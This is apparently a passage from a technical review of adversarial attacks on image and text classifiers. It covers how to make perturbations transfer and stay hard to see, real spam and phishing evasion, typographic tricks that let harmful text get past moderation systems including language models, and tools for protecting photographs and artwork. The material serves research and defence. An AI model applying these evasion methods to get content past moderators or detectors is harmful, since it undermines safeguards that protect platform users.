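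Their result in a 2021 contest is stronger evidence, because contestants had no access to the models they were attacking. Human referees scored each image's quality from 1 to 5, and gave no points if its content had changed. The team placed first out of 1,559 and beat the runner-up submissions by 4.6% on the final score and 23.9% on average image quality. It used eight models for training and eight for validation, so the result also required many surrogate models.

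A budget chosen this way doesn't help much when the target is far more robust than the validation models. On one adversarially trained network, the attack lowered accuracy only from 80.3% to 78.7%, and some of the successful perturbations were visible.

### Fewer pixels at the limit

Some methods keep the same budget but push fewer pixel values to the limit. The sign step used in most transfer attacks makes this harder, because it moves a value with a tiny gradient as far as one with a large gradient. In *Making Adversarial Examples More Transferable and Indistinguishable*, Zou, Duan and colleagues (2022) replaced the sign with the tanh function, which stays close to zero for small inputs and levels off at −1 and 1 for large ones. They also replaced momentum with Adam, a standard optimisation method. They report nearly 20% less change on average and higher success rates than earlier gradient-based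 attacks.

Dai and colleagues keep the base attack's direction and change how each step uses it. Their method, ST, solves

minimise −J(δ) + λ‖δ‖∞,  subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

J is the surrogate's loss, so the first term rewards fooling the surrogate. The second term penalises the largest change to any pixel value, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

ST keeps a running correction for each pixel value and subtracts it from the attack's next step. The correction grows while the perturbation at that value stays large. When the corrections add up to more than the limit set by λ, ST reduces them all by the same amount and sets the smallest to zero, so it pushes back only the values with the largest accumulated changes.

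The largest change usually still reaches the full budget, even though the formula penalises it. Dai and colleagues think the benefit comes from having fewer values at the limit. For MI-FGSM at 16/255, ST lowered LPIPS from 0.289 to 0.198, while the success rate rose from 42.9% to 44.2%. Judging by the PSNR scores, the root-mean-square change fell from about 11.5 levels to 8.6.

ST lowered LPIPS less for stronger attacks, by 12% for OPS and 7% for MDCSMEF, compared with 31% for MI-FGSM. Even with ST, MI-FGSM had a worse LPIPS than plain PGD at the same budget (0.155), though it succeeded more often.

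The choice of base attack makes a larger difference than ST does. At a success rate of about 50%, ST only lowered MI-FGSM's required budget from 22/255 to 20/255, still far above MDCSMEF's 6/255. This small reduction understates ST's benefit, because ST also improves the image at a given budget.

For each attack, Dai and colleagues chose the λ that gave the best visibility scores on the same 1,000 images they used for the results, so the improvements may be somewhat smaller on new images.

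### Colour distance and visibility maps

Other methods use a model of human vision to decide where and how to change the image. PerC-AL measures the change with a colour-difference formula fitted to human judgements, so it can make larger changes to colours where people are less sensitive. *AdvAD* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) tested PerC-AL with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The perturbations were faint, with an LPIPS of only 0.003, and fooled the surrogate on 98.8% of images, but they transferred poorly, fooling three other networks on just 17% to 24%.

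Three more recent methods aim for both transferability and imperceptibility. PS Attack uses a map of just-noticeable differences, which estimates how much each part of an image can change before a viewer would see it. CAME decides where to put the perturbation by combining several models' maps of the regions that matter most to their predictions. TESSER, which works only with vision transformers as surrogates, smooths the perturbation to remove fine noise.

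Dai and colleagues compared these methods with their own at a success rate of about 63%, using the vision transformer ViT-B/16 as the surrogate. NIQE scores how natural an image looks without comparing it with the original. Lower scores are better for both measures.

| Attack | LPIPS | NIQE |
|---|---|---|
| PS Attack | 0.320 | 8.23 |
| TESSER | 0.162 | 5.32 |
| CAME | 0.156 | 6.40 |
| MDCSMEF with ST | 0.113 | 5.28 |
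| OPS with ST | 0.042 | 4.83 |

OPS with ST had about a quarter of CAME's LPIPS, although it uses no model of human vision. Most of the difference probably comes from OPS. With this surrogate, ST lowered LPIPS by an average of only 7% across three attacks at 16/255. If ST had the same effect on OPS here, plain OPS would score about 0.045, still far below CAME. A strong attack can reach 63% with a small budget, and the small budget seems to preserve the image better than careful placement of a larger perturbation.

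Dai and colleagues ran this comparison themselves. The success rate again includes the surrogate, so 63% probably means about 58% on the other models. The comparison also had no human viewers, which matters especially for PS Attack because it relies on an estimate of what viewers notice. Even so, tuning alone is unlikely to explain the large gap between 0.042 and 0.156.

### Many small steps

AdvAD adapts its procedure from diffusion models, which generate an image by starting with random noise and gradually removing it. It mixes the original image with a fixed pattern of noise and then removes that noise in a set number of steps, without using a trained diffusion model. Without interference, this would return exactly the original image.

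At each step, AdvAD estimates the final image, computes the surrogate's gradient at that estimate, and uses the gradient to alter the noise slightly. The alterations add up to the perturbation, and a limit on each one keeps the total within the budget of 8/255. The alterations shrink as the surrogate's confidence in the correct label falls, so AdvAD adds little once the surrogate misclassifies the image.

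Using more steps makes each alteration smaller and the final perturbation fainter. The table gives the results of Li, He and colleagues for a ResNet-50 surrogate, with L2 distances converted to root-mean-square changes.

| Attack | Average change per value | LPIPS | Success on MobileNet-V2 | Success on Inception-v3 | Success on VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvAD, 1,000 steps | 0.7/255 | 0.0005 | 18.3% | 22.6% | 15.1% |
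| AdvAD, 100 steps | 1.3/255 | 0.0026 | 23.5% | 24.9% | 19.9% |
| AdvAD, 10 steps | 4.7/255 | 0.0547 | 44.3% | 37.6% | 42.9% |
| PGD | 5.4/255 | 0.0517 | 41.4% | 36.7% | 36.0% |

All three versions of AdvAD fooled the surrogate on at least 99.7% of images. Increasing the number of steps from 10 to 1,000 cut the average change to the image by 85%, but the success rate on VGG-19 fell from 42.9% to 15.1%. Li, He and colleagues describe a clear negative correlation between imperceptibility and transferability, as the geometry of transfer predicts.

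The faintest version may transfer even less than the table suggests. The success rate on Inception-v3 hardly changed between 100 and 1,000 steps, so some of the errors counted as successes may be on photographs that the network would have misclassified without the perturbation.

Li, He and colleagues suggest 50 steps as the best compromise for ResNet-50, because their curves for transfer and visibility cross there. But the crossing point depends on how they scaled the two axes. An attacker who needs a particular success rate would use the largest number of steps that still achieves that rate.

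### Editing the image in a latent space

A generative model can also replace noise with changes that look like part of the picture. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*, introduced DiffAttack, which uses the image generator Stable Diffusion. They wanted to improve on earlier attacks that changed colours or attributes, which looked natural but transferred less well than pixel noise. DiffAttack works as follows:

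1. Convert the photograph to a latent representation and run the generator's noise removal backwards for several steps. The generator can rebuild the photograph from the result.
2. Adjust the noisy latent representation so that the rebuilt image fools the surrogate.
3. Flatten the generator's cross-attention map, which shows the parts of the image it associates with the label. This treats the generator as a second surrogate, on the theory that a change that hides the dog from it may also hide the dog from other models.
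4. Keep the self-attention maps, which reflect the layout of the image, close to those of the original.

Running the process further backwards in the first step gives the attack more freedom to change the image but also distorts the image more. Chen, Chen and colleagues describe the choice of how far to run it as a trade-off between imperceptibility and attack success.

*Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) uses only Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, which compresses an image into a latent code and decodes it again. The attack, LTA, adjusts the code so that the decoded image fools the surrogate under random resizing and cropping. Every ten steps, it blurs the changes to the code to suppress local artefacts. The resulting perturbations are mostly smooth and coarse.

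Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues also ran a small user study in which eight people saw one image at a time and said whether it was original or modified. The table compares four attacks made on ResNet-50, the surrogate, with success rates averaged over the other eight models. P2FA disrupts the surrogate's features, and GI-FGSM is a momentum attack.

| Images | Success on unseen models | LPIPS | PSNR | Judged original |
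|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | – | – | – | 91.5% |
| DiffAttack | 45.9% | 0.124 | 23.3 | 57.0% |
| GI-FGSM | 46.2% | 0.323 | 25.9 | 19.2% |
| P2FA | 81.3% | 0.232 | 26.9 | 11.5% |
| LTA | 88.7% | 0.235 | 22.3 | 19.0% |

DiffAttack and GI-FGSM have almost the same success rate, which is rare in comparisons that use human viewers. People judged DiffAttack's images to be original three times as often as GI-FGSM's. DiffAttack also scored better on LPIPS, but GI-FGSM scored better on PSNR because DiffAttack makes larger changes to pixel values, though these are harder to recognise as tampering.

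DiffAttack's images were still noticeable. Viewers called 43% of them modified, compared with only 8.5% of unaltered images. They were clearly not just guessing, even though the 57% of DiffAttack's images that they didn't call modified is close to the 50% that Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues give as the chance level.

LTA fooled nearly twice as many unseen models as GI-FGSM and was about equally noticeable. It also beat P2FA on both success and appearance. But viewers recognised about four in five of its images as modified, so it is better described as strong than as imperceptible.

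LTA's nominal budget of 16/255 is misleading because the attack discourages larger changes but doesn't forbid them. Its PSNR implies a root-mean-square change of about 19.7 levels, which would be impossible under a strict limit of 16. Some of that change comes from the autoencoder, since encoding and decoding a photograph without attacking it changes the values by about 12.8 levels. The success rate stayed at about 90% for nominal budgets between 4/255 and 32/255.

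In LTA, higher success still comes with more visible changes. Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues found that blurring reduced the success rate, including the surrogate, from 98.2% to 89.9% and LPIPS from 0.381 to 0.235. Running the attack for more steps raised success but lowered image quality.

### Natural-looking changes of colour and texture

*Unrestricted* attacks limit neither the pixel values nor their distance from the original. DiffAttack is one example. Liu, Zhang and Zhang built another, which changes an image's colours and textures by altering the average and spread of its features inside an encoder. On the adversarially trained network mentioned earlier, it was far more effective than their noise attack, lowering accuracy from 80.3% to 47.8%. Adversarial training against small pixel changes seems to give limited protection against this kind of edit.

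Whether such a change counts as imperceptible depends on whether the viewer can compare it with the original. The white-box results from Li, He and colleagues in the table show how much the two cases can differ. LPIPS compares the altered image with the original, while MUSIQ rates the quality of the altered image alone (higher is better). NCF recolours the image, and ACA edits it with a diffusion model.

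| Attack on ResNet-50 | Average change per value | LPIPS | MUSIQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvAD, 1,000 steps | 0.7/255 | 0.0005 | 56.4 |
| PGD | 5.4/255 | 0.052 | 52.2 |
| DiffAttack | 20/255 | 0.113 | 55.7 |
| ACA | 34/255 | 0.338 | 55.5 |
| NCF | 49/255 | 0.305 | 49.1 |

ACA changed pixel values about six times as much as PGD did, yet its images had better MUSIQ scores. The edit would be obvious next to the original, but someone who saw only the edited image might take it for an ordinary photograph. "Unsuspicious" is therefore more accurate than "imperceptible", and measures such as LPIPS can't test for it because they compare the image with the original.

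Aiming for a natural-looking result is also less reliable than keeping the perturbation small. Li, He and colleagues found that unrestricted attacks worked fairly well on simple images but produced obviously unnatural colours, textures and artefacts in complex ones. NCF's low MUSIQ score is consistent with that finding.

Unrestricted attacks can also change what the picture shows. If an edit makes a wolf look like a husky to people, a classifier that labels it "husky" hasn't made a mistake. A modest pixel budget makes this unlikely, but an unrestricted attack needs another check, so the 2021 contest had referees judge the content of each image.

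## Images and text that people must recognise and classifiers must miss

Some attackers want people to recognise content that a classifier misses. A spammer's advertisement earns nothing if nobody can read it, and viewers of a pirated boxing match must be able to follow the fight. The people who receive such content may not care that someone has altered it. If they don't, the alteration can be as obvious as the attacker likes, as long as people can still recognise the content.

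If nobody minds seeing the perturbation, the larger size that a transfer attack needs is mostly no longer a drawback. The attacker can go far beyond the customary limit of 16/255, or ignore pixel limits and crop, cover or recolour the image. But the audience must still be able to make out the content, and if the attacker wants a password or a payment, the audience must also trust what it sees.

### Which attackers need an invisible change

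*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) sorts attacks by what the attacker is free to submit. The table lists its five categories with an example of each.

| Category | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, changed so that nobody can tell it from the original | None found |
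| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match without permission |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that seems real to a person | A disguise that gets a banned person past cameras and guards |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain content or function | Spam and malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

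For the first category, in which the change must be invisible, they found no compelling example of a real product or service to attack. Many attackers would benefit from a less noticeable change, because it gives them deniability or delays discovery of the attack. But these attackers could still succeed with a visible change or by starting from a different input.

A common motivating example is a stop sign altered so that self-driving cars misread it. An attacker could compute a subtle pattern and print it on the sign. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could also put a bag over the sign or knock it down. These attacks work on every model, in any light, and require no knowledge of machine learning.

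How much an attacker can change depends partly on whether the viewer wants the attack to succeed. People watching a pirated match do, so they tolerate odd cropping or a stream filmed off a television. When someone posts intimate images to harass a person, the audience is neutral, and the images only have to show clearly who the person is. A security guard wants to stop the attacker, so a disguise has to look like a real face, but it doesn't have to resemble the attacker's own face, which the guard has never seen.

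Research on defences mostly assumes that the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may change it only within a limit on the norm of the change. Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty papers that make this assumption. It doesn't fit a spammer, who composes the image from scratch and so has no original from which to measure a distance.

### Ad blocking as a counterexample

Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018), in *AdVersarial*, replied that ad blocking does call for imperceptible changes. They studied blockers that detect advertisements by their appearance instead of by web addresses and page code. A publisher trying to evade such a blocker has reason not to spoil the page for readers, and regulations require it to keep its advertisements recognisable as advertisements. It also needs to get a particular advertisement through, so it cannot keep producing new ones until one passes.

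They attacked seven visual classifiers with material from ten news websites. Two networks that classify the separate frames of a page missed every advertisement under perturbations of at most 2/255, and a third, which detects the advertising industry's disclosure logo, failed at 4/255. Against a network that detects advertisements in screenshots of whole pages, a single reusable perturbation of at most 4/255 hid 95% of the advertisements on the BBC's website.

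Such small budgets were enough because these were white-box attacks. The blocker runs in the reader's browser, so a publisher can download it and compute gradients. The publisher is the best example of an attacker who needs a faint perturbation, but it also has the access that makes one easy to produce. The example therefore gives no reason to think that an attacker restricted to transfer would also need a faint perturbation.

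This attacker may also not need the perturbation to be imperceptible. Readers see the advertisement either way and have no clean copy to compare it with, so a little grain would hardly matter. The attack would still work if some of them noticed it. Tramèr and colleagues treated a small norm as sufficient for imperceptibility, though attentive viewers can notice some perturbations at 4/255.

### Distorted images on social media

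The best field evidence on visible changes comes from Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019), whose *Stealthy Porn* studied pornographic images that carry a web address, account name or QR code to promote sex apps, gambling sites and similar businesses. From March to August 2018, they collected 4.04 million images from two Chinese platforms that ban such material, the forum site Baidu Tieba and the microblog service Sina Weibo. They found 4,353 distorted promotional images that at least one of four widely used detectors missed.

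Anyone could see the distortions, but the subject was still obvious to a person, which was enough for the advertiser. About half of the images had added noise, and about a third had something covering part of the picture. Others were blurred, rotated or recoloured, and nearly a fifth combined at least three kinds of distortion.

The four detectors, which included services from Google and Baidu, each caught between 28% and 40% of these images, and 35.6% of the images got past all four. These figures exaggerate how well distortion works in general, because the researchers kept only images that had fooled at least one detector.

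Yuan, Tang and colleagues also looked through their finds for the nearly invisible perturbations that most research papers study, but found no clean-looking image that evaded every detector. To check that their search tool could find such images, they made 200 nearly invisible white-box examples against one of the detectors, an open model from Yahoo. The Yahoo model missed all 200, but the search tool caught 196, so invisible perturbations would probably have turned up if the advertisers had been using them.

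Researchers in other areas of security have reached a similar view. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), a joint industry-academic project led by Apruzzese could not identify a real attacker who computes gradients. The evidence is a few years old, and better tools may have changed attackers' habits since. But crude methods take less effort, and an advertiser who can blur a picture in a second has little reason to train surrogate models.

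The advertisers relied on volume instead. The largest campaign used 1,325 images, 1,238 of them variants of a single picture. Another image was posted 4,171 times from 251 accounts. Posting at this volume exposed the accounts to bans, much as flagged queries can expose an attacker who probes a moderation system. By the end of August 2018, Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the 3,080 Tieba accounts involved, although most of the Weibo accounts were still active.

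These results may not apply everywhere. A smaller search of 80,000 images on Twitter found only six examples. Yuan, Tang and colleagues attribute the difference to stricter censorship in China, which gives advertisers there more reason to disguise their images.

### Text that people read and moderators miss

Visible changes can exploit a much wider gap when the classifier never receives what the reader sees. Most text moderation systems read text as a sequence of *tokens* (words or pieces of words), while a reader also sees how it looks on the screen. In *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026) used formatting and layout to keep harmful phrases readable to people inside otherwise harmless text, and tested whether automated moderators still flagged it.

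They measured legibility in two rounds. In the first, 120 people compared 108 typographic arrangements, and the researchers kept the 21 that were easiest to read. In the second, 250 people each judged 21 passages and typed out any harmful words they found. When the researchers checked these answers, they found that some people had claimed to recognise a phrase but typed the wrong words. After the check, average recognition of the harmful content was 80%, ranging from 72% to 92% across the arrangements.

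The participants had been warned that they might see harmful language, so people scrolling past the same text would probably recognise it less often. But they weren't just answering "yes" to everything. When Yang and colleagues gave other groups the same warning but only harmless text, those groups reported harmful content about 3% of the time.

The moderation systems did far worse when the researchers tested the most legible arrangement on ten of them, including commercial services from Amazon and Microsoft and general language models such as GPT-4o. These systems had flagged between 45% and 100% of the harmful phrases in plain form, depending on the system and the type of content. With the altered typography, none flagged more than 17% in any category, and several flagged nothing. Older attacks that misspell or replace words let between 5% and 63% of harmful content through, depending on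 the system. Newer models may do better.

A single arrangement, chosen only for how well people could read it, worked on ten different systems without a surrogate model or gradients. Such an attack can transfer between systems with dissimilar parameters because they all discard much the same visual information before they start. Transfer is easy when every possible target misses the same information and the attacker doesn't have to hide the change.

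Yang and colleagues still describe a clear trade-off between concealing the harmful content and keeping it recognisable, and arrangements that obscured the letters were among the hardest for people to read. But across the arrangements that people could read well, recognition by people was only weakly related to detection by software. An attacker could therefore make the content much harder for software to detect before losing many readers.

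### When the audience has to trust the page

A phishing page imitates a company's website so that visitors will type in their passwords. The page must be convincing as well as legible, because a suspicious visitor will leave. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) tested whether the changes that get a page past a detector also make people suspicious.

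The researchers trained a detector that caught 98% of ordinary phishing pages and wrongly flagged 4% of legitimate ones. They then made four kinds of altered page that evaded it, and added real pages that had got past a security company's detector in July 2022. Each of the 470 participants saw screenshots of 15 pages, each for a different well-known brand, and rated how likely each page was to be genuine. Half the participants saw ordinary phishing pages among the legitimate ones, and the other half saw the altered pages and the real evasive pages instead.

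| Type of phishing page | Share that people identified as phishing |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, which the detector usually catches | 51% |
| Altered with typing errors | 85% |
| Altered in one of three other ways | 50–56% |
| Real pages that had evaded a company's detector | 63% |

(The 51% doesn't mean that people were guessing. They took only about 14% of legitimate pages for phishing.)

Three of the four alterations fooled the detector without making the pages easier for people to spot than ordinary phishing pages. One of these replaced the page's background, a change that covers much of the screen and would be very large under any norm. Yet only about 4% of the 89 explanations analysed for those pages mentioned the background. About three-quarters of the explanations for pages with typing errors mentioned the errors, although a few wrong letters change very few pixels.

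People's suspicion is therefore poorly related to how much of the image has changed. Visitors expect a company to spell its own name correctly, but they have little idea which background its login page should have. People who said they often visited a brand's website were slightly worse at judging its pages, and Yuan, Hao and colleagues suspect that overconfidence is the reason.

Participants spotted a higher share of the real evasive pages than of ordinary phishing pages, by 12 percentage points. Some phishers may therefore lose victims by evading classifiers. But different criminals made the two sets of pages, so the evasive ones may simply have been worse imitations. In all of these tests, participants knew they were looking for phishing and had as long as they wanted, so their scores are probably an upper limit on how well people would do when busy with something else.

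### What recognisable content gives a detector

A visible attack has a weakness that an invisible one lacks, because if people can still recognise the content, the information they use must be in the image or text, and a detector could in principle use it too. Yuan, Tang and colleagues built their search tool on this idea. The advertisers could not obscure everything, because the picture still had to attract viewers and show them how to get in touch.

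The tool works in four steps:

1. Look for text or a QR code, and discard any image that has neither.
2. Find each person in the image and mark out the pixels that belong to that person.
3. Judge each person separately, so that distortions elsewhere in the picture have less influence.
4. If any of these regions is pornographic, check whether the existing detectors miss the image as a whole.

A distortion in one corner can mislead a classifier that evaluates the whole image at once. This tool needs only one clear enough region, so an advertiser who wants to avoid detection has to obscure every revealing part of the picture, which makes the image lose its appeal.

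The tool found 212 of the 250 promotional images in a set of 500 that the researchers had labelled by hand, and wrongly flagged 21 of the other 250, giving a recall of 85% and a precision of 91%. It missed 26 of the remaining 38 promotional images because it failed to detect the text, not because the distortion hid the people. Reading the contact details reliably would therefore have been the most useful improvement.

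The precision would be much lower on a real platform, because only about one in a thousand of the collected images was promotional pornography of this kind. If the tool wrongly flagged 21 out of every 250 ordinary images, it would raise over 300,000 false alarms in 4 million images, so a platform would need further checks before removing anything. The tool also processed only 26 images a minute on one graphics card, though more hardware would speed it up. Yuan, Tang and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knew its design could craft images to evade it.

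Crude attacks are also repetitive. Of the 4,353 images, 3,981 shared pornographic content with at least one other image in the set, so a platform that recognised one could search for others with the same content. Gilmer and colleagues point out that if attackers choose their distortions without targeting a particular detector, the distortions follow a stable pattern. The defender can then collect examples and train on them, which gives an advantage only until the attackers change their methods.

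Text classifiers don't receive the appearance of the page. A system that examined text as displayed on screen would at least receive the cues that readers rely on, though it might then be open to attacks on images. Yang and colleagues found that lowering the score at which a system flags text helped little and made it less accurate overall. They expect that an effective defence will require changes inside the model, so that it treats the same words alike however they are presented. Operators who rent a moderation service generally can't make these changes themselves.

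### Why robustness within a small budget says little

None of the distortions described above has to stay within the budgets used in adversarial training, such as 8/255. A dark patch over pale skin can change pixel values by 200 levels, and a slight rotation can change some by even more. A model can be perfectly robust at 8/255 and still fail on both.

Yuan, Tang and colleagues argue that defences against small perturbations would do poorly on promotional images because the distorted picture is so far from the original. The training doesn't teach the model to give two such distant images the same label. Similarly, Liu, Zhang and Zhang found that changing colours and textures was far more effective against an adversarially trained network than their noise attack.

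A robustness score also rests on the assumption that the attacker has to use a particular image. Advertisers and spammers can choose another or make many versions of the same one. Suppose each version has a 5% chance of getting past a detector, independently of the others. With 50 versions, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Versions of one picture aren't really independent, so the true figure would be lower, but the detector's ordinary error rate clearly matters a great deal to this attacker. Better resistance to tiny perturbations won't help if the detector makes more errors on everything else. Gilmer and colleagues similarly argue that a classifier that is worse at recognising ordinary stop signs isn't obviously an improvement just because it resists imperceptible changes.

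A model that fails at 2/255 is also vulnerable to an attacker who may make larger changes, since that attacker can still make small ones. Small-budget tests can expose a weak model, but passing them is poor evidence that a moderation system will withstand real attacks. A more relevant test would apply the distortions attackers actually use, at every strength that leaves the content recognisable to people.

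### Protecting photographs and artwork

People also use perturbations to protect their own pictures. Someone who posts a family photograph may not want a company to train a face-recognition system on it, and an illustrator may not want an image generator to learn her style. Both can add a perturbation before publishing, but they don't know which model they need to fool, so they depend on transfer. Visibility matters more to them than to a spammer, who can accept a blurred advertisement, because they want the picture to look good. For the illustrator, a visible perturbation also spoils the work she is selling.

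The best-known tool for photographs is *Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020). It alters each photograph so that a network's internal features for the face move towards those of another person. A company that trains on the altered photographs learns the wrong features for that face, and should fail to recognise the person in a new, unaltered picture. The tool limits visibility with DSSIM, the inverted form of SSIM, instead of a pixel norm. Shan and colleagues reported protection rates above 95% in their main tests, and above 80% when the company also had some unaltered photographs of the person.

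The tool's developers considered the changes imperceptible, but some early users did not. Kashmir Hill, a *New York Times* reporter who tried the tool on her family's photographs in 2020, wrote that it gave her three-year-old daughter what looked like facial hair. The tool tends to shift a photograph towards a very different face, often one of the opposite sex, and traces of that face can show.

Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) developed *Glaze* to protect artwork by shifting an image's features towards a different artistic style. An image generator trained on the protected works should imitate the wrong style. They surveyed more than 1,000 artists and used the artists' ratings to judge both the protection and the damage to the picture. At an LPIPS limit of 0.05, the protection succeeded more than 92% of the time under normal conditions and more than 85% of the time against the countermeasures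 they tried. Most of the artists found changes of that size acceptable.

That limit is close to the LPIPS of 0.058 that Zhao and colleagues measured for PGD at 8/255, a level that most attentive viewers noticed in photographs of birds. The two scores may not be strictly comparable, since LPIPS depends on the network used to compute it. Artists who accept a change may also have noticed it and decided that the protection justifies a faint texture. The developers warn that the changes are more visible on flat colours and smooth backgrounds, so they affect an illustrator who works in that style more than a painter with heavy brushwork. Users can choose a weaker setting, which is harder to see but protects less.

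The owner is at a further disadvantage because they have to act first. An advertiser whose image is blocked can post another, but an owner publishes a photograph once, and the perturbation then has to work on every model trained on it afterwards. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) based their criticism on this asymmetry in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*. They showed that a company could collect protected photographs and wait for a better recognition model, which the old perturbations no longer fooled. A company that didn't want to wait could use the public protection tool to train its model to resist the perturbations.

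*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested Glaze and two other art protection tools against imitators who first processed the protected images with simple, widely available methods. Human judges compared the resulting imitations with ones made from unprotected art, and the comparisons showed that processing had removed much of the protection each tool provided. The paper concluded that such tools give artists a false sense of security.

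Glaze's developers don't claim that it is permanent, and they have updated it in response to attacks. Even an imperfect tool may deter an imitator who doesn't bother to process the images. But an update doesn't protect copies that someone has already downloaded. The owner also can't compensate with a much stronger perturbation, as a spammer could, because it would damage the picture they want to protect.
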